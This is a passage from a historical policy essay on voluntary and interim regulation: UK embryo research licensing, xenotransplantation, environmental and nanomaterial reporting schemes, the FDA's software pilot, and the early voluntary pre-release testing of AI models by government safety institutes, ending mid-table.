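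The two American schemes lasted for different reasons. The NIH had strong leverage over most of the people it needed to reach and could change its rules as the evidence changed. Nearly all developers cooperated with the FDA, which made compulsion seem unnecessary but also left the agency without a penalty for a developer who declines to consult.

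## Licensing IVF and embryo research before the law, 1982 to 1991

British embryo researchers in the 1980s had an unusual reason to accept voluntary review. They wanted the law to license their research and feared it would be banned instead.

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising an egg outside the body and transferring the embryo to a woman's womb. The first child conceived by IVF, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. Her birth gave hope to infertile couples, but it also meant that scientists could keep human embryos alive in a laboratory and study them, and no British law dealt with what they might do next. Earlier voluntary schemes had guarded against poisoning and infection, but the scheme for IVF and embryo research had to deal mainly with a moral disagreement that animal tests could not settle.

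### The Warnock inquiry

In July 1982 ministers appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), usually called the Warnock report, describes a public feeling that "events were moving too fast for their implications to be assimilated". Peter Braude, an embryo researcher at the time, said in a 2023 talk that the government had set up a committee, as governments do when they don't know what to do, according to a write-up by the Progress Educational Trust, a fertility charity.

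The committee had 16 members, including doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, a later study of the debate, reports that the committee received evidence from about 300 expert individuals and organisations, plus 695 letters and submissions from the public.

The hardest question was how long scientists could keep an embryo for research. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to develop, and the British Medical Association preferred 14. The committee chose 14 days because the primitive streak, the first sign of an individual embryo taking shape, appears at about day 15. It admitted that there was no single biological dividing line, but thought a precise limit was needed to calm public anxiety. An inspector can also check a fixed number of days without settling what an embryo is.

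Members split over whether scientists could create embryos specially for research. A majority would have allowed it, and four members signed a dissent.

They agreed on the need for a statutory licensing authority, independent of the government, health authorities and research institutions. Its chairman and a substantial share of its members would be lay people, because the questions were not mainly medical. The authority would license clinics and, separately, each research project. A scientist would have to explain why the project needed human embryos, roughly how many, and for how many days. Inspectors would visit, Parliament would receive an annual report, and unlicensed work on embryos would be a crime.

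Only Parliament could create the authority. The committee called creating it by far its most urgent recommendation, since none of the others could have any practical effect until it existed.

### Powell's bill and the voluntary authority

Enoch Powell, who had set up the voluntary drugs committee as health minister, tried to legislate without waiting for the government. His Unborn Children (Protection) Bill would have made it a crime to possess a human embryo except to transfer it to a patient, which would have stopped research. Doctors would also have needed the Secretary of State's authority to fertilise an egg. In February 1985 the Commons gave the bill its second reading by 238 votes to 66.

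The Medical Research Council (MRC), which distributes public money for research, and the Royal College founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority a month later. AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, a catalogue entry for the College's archives, describes it as an interim measure until the government legislated. Braude remembered its first meeting as three days before Powell's "bombshell", which is hard to reconcile with the Authority being founded in March. His broader point, that the two bodies were already planning the scheme when the bill appeared, is plausible because the Warnock report had come out the previous July.

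The MRC was paying for two embryo research programmes that Powell's bill would have made illegal, and Braude worked on one of them. He gathered scientists and clinicians to brief MPs, and they sat in the corridors of Parliament through the night working on amendments. Opponents then made long speeches until the bill ran out of time.

Parliamentary procedure, rather than the voluntary authority, defeated Powell's bill to ban embryo research. The authority was only weeks old during much of the struggle and had no record to show. But it could give MPs who disliked unsupervised research an alternative to voting for the ban, because supporters of research could point to a body that was already applying limits and ask for a law that did the same.

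That argument had grown stronger by January 1988, when Lord Ennals told the Lords that the scientists had shown "a deep sense of responsibility" under voluntary control (Hansard, 1988). He wanted the research to continue under a statutory authority. Embryo researchers needed a record of good behaviour to get a statute that would let their work continue, while a drug company under the 1963 scheme might have hoped that good behaviour would postpone a statute.

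### How the authority worked

The authority approved both centres that offered IVF and individual research projects, as the Warnock committee had proposed. A centre applied with its research proposals, and members of the authority normally visited before deciding. The surviving papers include minutes, completed applications and reports of these visits.

Lay people sat on the authority alongside doctors and scientists, and its chairman, Dame Mary Donaldson, was a former nurse and Lord Mayor of London. But the authority was less independent than the Warnock committee had wanted, because the MRC helped to run it, housed it in its London premises, and funded the kind of research it judged. Lord Skelmersdale, speaking for the government, called the arrangement "a form of professional self-regulation".

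The authority cost £82,000 to run in 1985-86 and was estimated to cost £79,000 the following year (Hansard, 1986). The minister who gave these figures could not say how much was public money, because the College had agreed to pay a share but had not settled the amount. Another minister said that the health department had "noted with interest" the authority's first annual report (Hansard, 1986). Ministers were keeping their distance from the body, although they had been advised to give its work to a public authority.

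The annual reports contained details of the approved centres. In December 1989, an MP asked which establishments provided IVF or did research on it. The junior health minister, Virginia Bottomley, replied that the authority had approved "a number of centres" since 1985 and that copies of its report were in the Library, but she gave no list or total (Hansard, 1989).

Refusals are harder to trace. The archive catalogue mentions a 1999 agreement to destroy unsuccessful applications, but some notes in the same entry seem to belong to other College records, so the agreement may not concern IVF clinics. We cannot judge how strict the members were from a list of approved centres unless we also know how many applicants they turned away or persuaded to change their plans.

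### The limit on embryos

The authority's hardest test was over how many embryos doctors could transfer during treatment. Transferring several at once raises the chance of pregnancy, but also the chance of twins, triplets or more, who are more likely to be born dangerously early. The authority's guidelines set a limit of three embryos, or four in exceptional cases.

This rule was difficult to enforce at a private clinic. Patients were often desperate for a child and might have only one or two attempts, so they could want more embryos transferred, and a clinic with a higher pregnancy rate would attract more patients. Ian Craft, one of the best-known IVF doctors of the period, moved to the private Humana Hospital in London in 1985. In the Progress Educational Trust's *The death of an IVF legend* (2019), his former colleague Joyce Harper recalls that in his early days he transferred multiple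 embryos, which sometimes led to multiple pregnancies and selective abortion. She does not mention any dispute with the authority.

Some doctors defied the scheme, according to the lawyer Montgomery in *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism*, an analysis of the 1990 Act. He refers to the scheme's "difficulties" with practitioners who were confident enough that they were right to disregard peer pressure. He names nobody and does not say which guideline they ignored, so the size of the problem is unclear from his remark.

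A university scientist who ignored the authority risked losing the MRC's support, but a private clinic funded by patients' fees had no grant to lose and could lawfully continue without the authority's approval. Publicity might have put off some patients, but others could have taken a clinic's reputation for transferring too many embryos as a sign that it was trying harder. The authority therefore had more control over research, which Parliament was threatening to ban, than over the treatment of patients.

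### From voluntary to interim

In December 1986 the government, which had already consulted on the Warnock report, began a second consultation. It received almost 200 detailed responses. About 70 per cent, including the voluntary authority's own, favoured an independent licensing authority. Another 6 per cent wanted direct control by the Secretary of State, and 3 per cent preferred to keep control voluntary.

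In a White Paper in November 1987, ministers accepted the case for a statutory authority and promised legislation during that Parliament, but took no position on embryo research. They planned to offer Parliament a free vote between two clauses, one banning the research and the other allowing it under licence (Hansard, 1987).

This caution explains much of the delay. Parliament had banned commercial surrogacy agencies in 1985, within a year of the Warnock report, because nearly everybody agreed on the ban. A minister later recalled how quickly that bill had passed (Hansard, 1990). But embryo research divided each of the main parties, and no government was eager to back either side.

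According to Braude, the voluntary authority changed its name to the Interim Licensing Authority in December 1988. The MRC and the College remained its sponsors. Braude gives no reason for the change, but the word "interim" suited people who had asked for a statute and been promised one. It signalled to clinics that legal control was coming, and it made it a little more awkward for ministers to treat the voluntary scheme as permanent. In October 1989 the government was still saying that it would legislate "at the earliest opportunity" (Hansard, 1989).

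When the bill came before Parliament, a medical advance helped its supporters. Doctors at London's Hammersmith Hospital announced the first pregnancies after preimplantation genetic diagnosis, in which a laboratory tests embryos for an inherited disease before transfer. Braude called the case "hard to vote against", since the technique clearly depended on embryo research. He had campaigned for years to protect that research, so he is not neutral, but his explanation is credible because the announcement gave MPs a concrete benefit to weigh against the moral objection.

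*The embryo as moral work object*, a study of staff in this field, gives more weight to the proposed licensing authority, which it calls crucial to the Act's passage because the authority promised public accountability. The two explanations fit together quite well, since the pregnancies gave MPs a reason to allow research and licensing meant they could do so without leaving the decisions to scientists.

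### What the 1990 Act copied and added

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November 1990. The new Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority took over licensing on 1 August 1991, more than six years after the voluntary scheme began.

The new authority worked in much the same way as its predecessor, licensing treatment centres and research projects, inspecting them and publishing annual reports. The Act also adopted the Warnock committee's research limit, so nobody may keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears.

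The Act's biggest addition was legal force. Creating, keeping or using an embryo outside the body without a licence became a criminal offence, and penalties under the Act run to ten years in prison, according to LaTourelle's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*. The authority could issue binding directions and revoke the licence of a clinic that ignored them. It also had to write a code of practice. Breaking the code was not a crime, but the authority could consider a breach when deciding whether to revoke a licence. Montgomery expected this to end the problem of doctors who ignored peer pressure.

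Clinics that were refused a licence also gained the right to have the full authority rehear their case, and then to appeal to a court on a point of law. Parliament dealt with matters that no voluntary committee could have settled, such as who counts as the legal parent of a child born from a donated egg. It also required a licence for donor insemination, which was much older than IVF and which the law had never regulated.

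Under the government's plan, the chairman and at least half of the authority's members had to be lay people. Ministers appointed the members, but the authority made its own licensing decisions. Its funding raised a new doubt about its independence. In 1995 the MP Bob Spink said that clinics' licence fees would supply about 70 per cent of its income, and asked whether this put "the gamekeeper a little too close to the poacher" (Hansard, 1995). The voluntary authority had depended on the profession's sponsors instead.

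The most important addition for patients' children was probably a central register, to which clinics now had to report all treatments and their results. The Warnock committee had suggested that such a register could let people find out at 18 whether they were born through one of the new techniques, but it made no firm proposal because of worries about completeness and confidentiality.

Nobody kept an equivalent national register before August 1991. In the 1988 debate Lord Skelmersdale could say only that between 1,500 and 2,000 children a year "are thought to be born" through donor insemination. At that rate, some 10,500 to 14,000 were born in the seven years between the Warnock report and the start of the register. Any of them who want to identify their donor have to rely on whatever the clinic kept, or on a DNA match, because the licensing law could not recover information that nobody had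 recorded.

Parliament has since revised the Act several times, including a major overhaul in 2008. In June 2026 Baroness Deech, who once chaired the authority, opened a Lords debate on whether fertility law was still adequate. She warned that being first to regulate "risks us falling behind" (Hansard, 2026).

### The xenotransplantation authority, 1997 to 2006

Ministers used the word "interim" again in 1997, when they created the UK Xenotransplantation Interim Regulatory Authority. Xenotransplantation means transplanting living cells, tissues or organs from animals into people. Researchers hoped that genetically engineered pigs could relieve the shortage of human organs, but a pig virus might infect a patient and spread to others.

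The Pharma Letter's *UK to ban pig transplants to humans, says Dorrell* reported that the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, had appointed Lord Habgood to chair a national committee that an official advisory group had recommended. The group also wanted the committee to have a statutory basis eventually, according to *The demise of UKXIRA and the regulation of solid-organ xenotransplantation*. Until then, the committee would advise ministers on whether individual proposals were acceptable. Its decisions had no direct legal force, and the health department guidance supporting them applied only within the National Health Service.

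The authority received four applications between 1998 and 2003 and approved none, mostly because the applicants had not supplied enough information. Wright gives these figures in a *Book Review* (2006) of McLean and Williamson's *Xenotransplantation: Law and Ethics*. McLean and Williamson thought the lack of statutory backing would significantly hamper the authority. The lack of approvals is weak evidence that the authority was strict, because incomplete applications are easy to turn down and it never had to refuse a well-prepared team with patients waiting.

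By May 2006, its meeting notes recorded that very little was happening in the field. The government quietly disbanded the body that December, without passing the law that the advisory group had recommended. New guidance left reviews largely to research ethics committees, which handle all kinds of medical studies. *The regulation of xenotransplantation in the United Kingdom* criticises this change, arguing that a technology with such unusual risks needs specialist reviewers and national oversight.

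IVF clinics had thousands of patients, and opponents kept forcing the subject back into Parliament. Animal transplants had no such patient base or opposition in Britain by 2006, so ministers could close the interim authority without having to decide what should replace it if the technology revived.

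## When voluntary programmes fail, 1990 to 2022

Voluntary programmes multiplied in the 1990s, mostly in environmental policy. Mazurek's *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms* counts 42 that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and American trade associations developed at the federal level after 1988, with more than 7,000 participants by 1998. Most dealt with pollution rather than the launch of new products, but they gave economists enough cases to study why a firm would do something expensive that no law requires, and why so many programmes achieved little.

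### What refusal costs a firm

A voluntary agreement can benefit both a regulator and a polluter, because the polluter can choose the cheapest way to cut its pollution and the regulator saves some administration. The polluter still needs a reason to sign. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli supplied one by adding a background threat of legislation to the negotiation. They returned to the subject in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). Their models have a single polluter, so it cannot rely on others to cut pollution instead.

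Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, trace the threat of a law to consumers, who have to organise and lobby for it. Because this is expensive, firms can prevent a law by cleaning up just enough that the further improvement it would bring is not worth a campaign.

Suppose a law would be worth 20 to consumers and lobbying for it would cost them 15. If firms voluntarily do something worth 6 to consumers, the law would add only 14, which is less than the cost of lobbying. Consumers end up with 6, instead of the 5 they would have had after paying for a successful campaign. The firms may be better off too, if the voluntary measures cost them less than the law would have.

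Maxwell and his colleagues also tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using growth in the membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Firms reduced their releases when this measure rose. But people who join conservation groups may also complain to newspapers and boycott products, so some of the reduction may have come from fear of bad publicity.

For interim review, the reasoning comes down to a comparison that is much simpler than the published models. A firm submits its product when:

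cost of review < (extra chance of a statute if the firm refuses × cost of the statute to the firm) + expected harm to its reputation

The cost of review includes the cost of delay. The chance of a statute matters only to the extent that the firm's own refusal increases it.

Suppose a hypothetical firm would suffer no harm to its reputation from refusing review. Review would cost it 10 and a statute would cost it 50. If refusing would raise the chance of a statute by 30 percentage points, the expected cost of refusing is 0.30 × 50 = 15, which is more than 10, so the firm submits. At 5 points, the expected cost is only 2.5, so the firm does better to refuse. The break-even point is 20 points. Below that, a firm will submit only if it also expects refusal to harm its reputation, and at 5 points it must expect that harm to cost more than 7.5.

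### Many firms, and a threat that fades

The same threat is stronger in an industry with few firms, because legislators are likely to notice when one of three companies refuses review. In a crowded industry, each firm can reasonably think its refusal will make little difference.

Suppose there are six firms like the one in the example, and each refusal raises the chance of a statute by 5 percentage points. The table shows what one firm should expect to pay, counting only the cost of review and the added risk of a statute.

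| | The other five submit | The other five refuse |
|---|---|---|
| This firm submits | 10 | 22.5 |
| This firm refuses | 2.5 | 15 |

In both columns, a firm loses less by refusing, so all six refuse and each expects to lose 15. If all six had submitted, each would have lost only 10. This free-rider problem arises even though the threat is large enough to justify review for the industry as a whole.

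A trade association can raise participation in a voluntary programme by committing all its members at once. The associations behind the British drug and pesticide schemes did this, which partly explains why participation in both was so high. But firms can choose not to join an association, and Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, observed that such firms can still enjoy many of its collective benefits, such as the results of its lobbying.

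A voluntary agreement can survive some free riding. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that had to meet a collective target for reducing emissions or face a tax. They found that some firms still had an incentive to take part. In the invented example, if the government tolerates two refusals out of six but a third would raise the chance of a statute by 30 percentage points, each of the four remaining firms has a reason to submit, while the other two benefit without submitting.

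That is tolerable for pollution, where one factory can make up for another by cutting its emissions further. It is much less tolerable for hazardous products, since testing four drugs carefully does not make two untested ones any safer.

A threat can also weaken if the legislature loses interest. A refusal that once added 30 percentage points to the chance of a statute may then add only 10, which reduces the threat's value from 15 to 5. At that point, a firm that has submitted its products for years can save money by stopping, even though neither the review nor the hazard has changed.

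Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, raised the possibility that a government may offer firms publicity and modest technical help because political opposition has already ruled out anything stronger. If so, firms could reasonably take the offer as evidence that no law is coming.

### Responsible Care

American chemical companies had good reason to worry about their reputation in 1989. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, partly because of the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careless companies hurt the reputation of the others.

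That October the Chemical Manufacturers Association created a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to keep reducing its waste, for example, but did not specify by how much, so it could comply by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association did not require outside checks, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

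Responsible Care is a useful test of an industry's promises when nobody enforces them, although it did not review new products. American factories above a certain size had to report their toxic emissions to the EPA whether or not they belonged to the programme, so *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) could compare members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. The data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

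They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a factory of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below that amount. A firm's score was the average of its factories' scores, weighted by factory size.

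Large firms, well-known firms and firms that mainly made chemicals were more likely to belong to the programme, as the theory predicts for companies with the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Firms that polluted more than others of their type were also more likely to belong. Economists call it adverse selection when poor performers join a scheme to benefit from its good name.

The members then improved more slowly than the non-members. In one of King and Lenox's estimates, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while the members' rate rose by less than 2 points. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the members' disadvantage in relative performance was no longer statistically significant. But that test estimates the programme's effect only from firms that joined or left during the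 period, and most did neither.

King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that Responsible Care had slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it had not made them improve faster than other firms. The results also call for caution because members may have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were, and because the study did not measure accidents or worker safety. The whole industry also cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have helped non-members more than members, by drawing the attention of campaigners and others to firms outside it.

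They contrasted it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that one detailed study credited with greatly reducing the risk of accidents at American nuclear plants. The institute was backed by a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It had twice given the commission its own assessment of a plant, and one of these cases ended with an order to shut the plant down.

The chemical industry later tightened its programme. Responding to the study in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it said it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and that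 the more successful ones often have outsiders check compliance.

### Nanomaterials in Britain

Responsible Care at least had no trouble keeping its members, because a firm had to accept the codes to belong to the trade association. Government programmes that ask individual firms to come forward cannot rely on this. They can fail to recruit firms, or recruit them and get little useful information. Even an agency that gets useful information may have no legal power to act on it.

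Britain's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) had trouble recruiting participants for its voluntary programme on engineered nanomaterials, whose particles or fibres are usually less than 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. At this size a familiar substance can become stronger or more reactive, and possibly more toxic. Defra (2006) admitted there was very little evidence about the risks, which made it difficult to tell whether existing controls were adequate.

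In September 2006 the UK environment department launched a two-year scheme that asked companies and researchers to submit information on the physical and toxic properties of their materials. The scheme collected this information but did not review the materials. The minister, Lord Rooker, called it "critical that as many companies and organizations as possible get involved", according to Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering (2006) thought the scheme could usefully supplement government research into the risks but not replace it.

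Defra's voluntary reporting scheme had received six submissions by April 2007, two of them from academics. Bergeson (2007), in *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, reported that Defra believed more were on the way. Three more arrived before the scheme stalled. Bergeson (2008), in *DEFRA Posts Fifth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, recorded no new submissions for the quarter ending in December 2007, and her note on the sixth report the following May recorded none either.

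Defra's sixth report recommended that the scheme's objectives and data requirements "be more clearly articulated", according to Technology Law Source (2008). Officials also paid for a telephone survey to learn more about the firms they were trying to recruit, which suggests that they still knew little about them after 20 months.

The final total was 11 submissions, nine from industry and two from academics. Defra had published quarterly counts throughout but had not released a final review by January 2009 (CSEP Library, 2009). With so few submissions, the quality of the data hardly mattered. A company that did not take part faced no named penalty and no deadline for a law, and it did not stand out because almost no other companies took part either.

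### The American programme and the rule that followed

The EPA tried harder to recruit participants. It held its first public meeting on a voluntary programme in June 2005, and later contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations by letter, by phone and in meetings. The Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program opened in January 2008. The EPA asked companies to submit information they already had, preferably within six months, under the basic part of the programme, and to sponsor new tests under a second, in-depth part.

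By the six-month deadline, 16 companies and trade associations had reported on 91 materials. The totals had grown to 29 organisations and 123 materials by 8 December 2008, according to the EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). Only four companies had agreed to take part in the in-depth programme, and the agency concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily.

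These numbers compare well with Defra's 11, but the EPA estimated that companies had not reported about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market. It based this estimate on a comparison of the submissions with two public databases, one of nanomaterials for sale and the other of consumer products that claimed to contain them. Defra apparently had not made a similar comparison.

The 90 per cent figure is rough because one of the databases did not separate commercial materials from those sold only for research, and both relied on makers' unchecked claims about what their products contained. A more cautious count, which grouped materials by their underlying chemical, found 91 chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form. The submissions covered 28 of these, so the programme still missed more than two-thirds. Submissions showed commercial production for only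 15 of the 28, and the rest concerned research.

The information companies did submit was weakest on safety. Most companies described a material's physical properties, its uses and how they handled it. Very few supplied studies of its toxicity or of what happened to it in the environment. The Environmental Defense Fund also complained, in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data*, that companies had claimed much of the information as confidential, so the public could not see it.

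Getting more firms to take part would not necessarily have solved this problem. Firms in the basic programme were asked only for information they already had, so a company that had never tested its material for toxicity could take part in good faith without submitting any toxicity data. The in-depth programme was supposed to fill this gap, but testing costs money and can produce an unwelcome result, so firms had more to lose by joining it.

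Taking part could also attract the regulator's attention. The EPA said one of the programme's successes was helping it identify several companies that should already have filed legal notices about their carbon nanotubes and similar materials. Other firms unsure of their legal position could conclude that it was safer to say nothing.

The EPA called the programme successful on its interim results, though it acknowledged the gaps in the same report. The agency did learn a good deal about which materials existed, but "successful" is too generous for a programme meant to give regulatory decisions a firmer scientific basis.

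The Toxic Substances Control Act already required companies to notify the EPA before manufacturing a new chemical, and the agency had reviewed more than 50 such notices for nanoscale materials since January 2005. It could restrict a material's use, require respirators and gloves for workers, and order tests. The voluntary programme mattered most for nanoscale versions of chemicals already on the agency's official list, which did not count as new. The Act allowed the EPA to demand information about those too, but only after it wrote a rule.

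In January 2009 the EPA said that it would consider using these powers. It proposed a rule in April 2015 and published the final version on 12 January 2017 (Arnold & Porter, *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances*, 2017). The rule took effect on 14 August that year (*EPA Issues Final Guidance on Nanotechnology Reporting Rule*, 2018). A company that ignored the voluntary request in January 2008 therefore had more than nine years before this rule applied to it, and a threat that distant gives a firm little reason to cooperate.

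The EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) required companies that made, imported or processed the materials it covered to report to the agency and keep records. According to EPA guidance, the rule called for a single report of what a company already knew about exposure, health and safety. Compulsory reporting dealt with the shortage of participants, but the rule did not require companies to produce toxicity data they lacked or obtain premarket approval.

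### The FDA's software pilot

The FDA already had legal power over medical devices when it started its Software Precertification Pilot Program in July 2017. It wanted a quicker way to regulate software that diagnoses or treats disease. Developers may update such software often, but Congress designed the 1976 device law around physical equipment.

The idea was for FDA staff to first appraise how well a company designed, tested and monitored its software, including how it handled complaints, defects and security. A company with a good appraisal would get a shorter review of each product and would have to keep tracking how the product performed in use.

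The Paperwork Reduction Act limited the pilot to nine companies. It requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before collecting the same information from ten or more people or organisations. More companies may have been willing to take part. Those that did had a reason to cooperate, since a successful pilot might have led to faster reviews.

The FDA tested the method on applications it had already decided, and then on new ones, all of which still went through the normal process. The pilot therefore put no software on the market that the FDA would otherwise have kept off.

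The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) reports that the agency could not require companies to provide more information than the law already demanded. Companies volunteered a lot of information, but each worked differently, and staff found it hard to develop a consistent method from what they received. The FDA had also chosen not to fix its criteria in advance, to avoid constraining the design too early, so the first appraisals were too vague to support regulatory decisions. It eventually collected 250 possible measures of performance.

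Even with better measures, appraising the company would not have been enough, because a well-run company can still make a product that does not work for the patients who use it. The FDA concluded that an appraisal could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products, and that these checks were particularly valuable for novel or higher-risk ones.

The pilot also faced a more basic legal obstacle. To stay within existing law, the FDA had confined the formal use of its new approach to a procedure for devices with no equivalent already on sale. Few of the nine companies' products qualified, so the FDA could not test the approach on a broad range of products. When the FDA classifies a device under this procedure, it also sets requirements for later devices of the same kind, whoever makes them. Special conditions that it wrote for a company in the pilot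 would therefore have bound competitors that had never joined.

In September 2022 the FDA ended the Pre-Cert pilot and concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement" under its current powers. The pilot's web page said that a new system "would require a legislative change". RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* notes that at least one outside expert had warned the agency early on that it lacked the authority. A stronger threat of legislation might have brought Defra more submissions, but it could not have helped the FDA, because the FDA's volunteers were already cooperating and the agency needed Congress to change the law.

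## The first voluntary reviews of AI models, 2023 to 2025

American officials had even less legal power over AI models in 2023 than the FDA had over the software in its pilot. No law required anyone outside OpenAI to examine ChatGPT before its release in late 2022, and no federal agency could have blocked the next model because it looked unsafe. Governments instead asked AI companies for promises. By late 2024, government scientists were testing some new models before release, but the companies were free to ignore the results.

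### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House. According to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the seven companies committed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. The main method was red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful results out of a model. The areas the companies agreed to examine included biological and chemical risks, hacking skills and whether a model could copy itself.

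The commitments were meant to be temporary. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces their wording, which says that companies intended to keep them "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action". Lord Newton had told British drug companies much the same thing in 1963.

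But the drug companies had promised not to sell a new medicine until a committee approved it. The AI companies did not promise to wait for anyone's approval, or even to show the government a model before release. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that the companies had also not explained how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release. A company could find a serious problem, report it and still release the model without breaking its commitments.

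Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted government testers to examine AI models directly. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, he launched the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), which grew out of an existing government taskforce and was supposed to be ready in time for the models due in 2024. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness told MPs that those models would probably have 10 to 100 times as much money behind them as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, which had reportedly cost $60 million to train.

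Governments and companies also issued a joint statement at the summit. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders tested frontier models before and after deployment. The testing plan was voluntary, although UKTN (2023) reported at the time that this was unclear. The opposition Labour Party promised the same day to require independent testing before release if it won power.

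The Biden administration set up its own AI Safety Institute (US AISI) inside NIST, the standards agency, after an executive order that autumn.

In May 2024, 16 organisations, including Chinese and Emirati developers and most of the large American ones, made stronger promises at a summit in Seoul. Each would publish a safety framework that set thresholds, the levels of severe risk it considered intolerable. It would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not bring below those thresholds, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

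On paper, that commitment could stop a product, but it left companies to regulate themselves under public rules. The developer chose the threshold, decided whether its model had crossed it and judged whether its own fixes were good enough. Governments would contribute "as appropriate", and companies only had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved.

### Getting access to the models

The British institute had trouble getting access to models before their release. In spring 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute such access, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's Nick Clegg objected to separate procedures in every country and said his company mainly dealt with the American institute.

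The report may have overstated the problem, since companies and testers tend to keep quiet about unreleased models. It was also unclear who had broken a promise. *Safety first?* (2024), a critique by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as the companies that had committed to give access, but not Meta. The Bletchley statement does not settle the question, because no named company promises in it to hand over a particular model by a particular date. Sunak had announced "privileged access", and the companies could reasonably disagree with him about what that meant.

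Access improved that summer. UK AISI tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June and shared the results with its American counterpart. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an online commentary on the launch, suggests that the testers probably got only shallow access, because Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned deeper access. This inference rests only on Anthropic's silence, but the depth of access matters. Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn down a model's safety filters, which makes it easier to find out what the model is capable of.

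In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding that let US AISI examine major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

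Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) linked the timing of the agreements to a growing push for regulation, including a controversial bill in California. The threat of legislation may have encouraged the companies to sign, but they also stood to gain free expert testing and a good relationship with the government.

The British institute tested 16 models in its first year, up to November, according to Hersey's (2024) *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. Not all of these tests were reviews before release. UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report* shows that in April the institute had tested models that were already public.

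### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The two institutes published their first joint results on 19 November 2024. They had examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. They had "a limited period of access" to the model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) but did not say how many days it lasted.

Staff first ran trial versions of their tests to find faults that might make the model look less capable than it was. They adjusted the instructions and software, ran the full set and reviewed the results. In many tests the model worked as an agent, using software tools to complete a task in several steps. The testers' program sent the model the task and a list of tools, and the model replied with its reasoning and a proposed action. The program carried out the action on an isolated virtual computer and returned the result. This repeated until the model finished or ran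 out of steps.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers tests of the model's abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and of its safeguards. The institutes compared the model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models. The scores show what a leading model could do in autumn 2024.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
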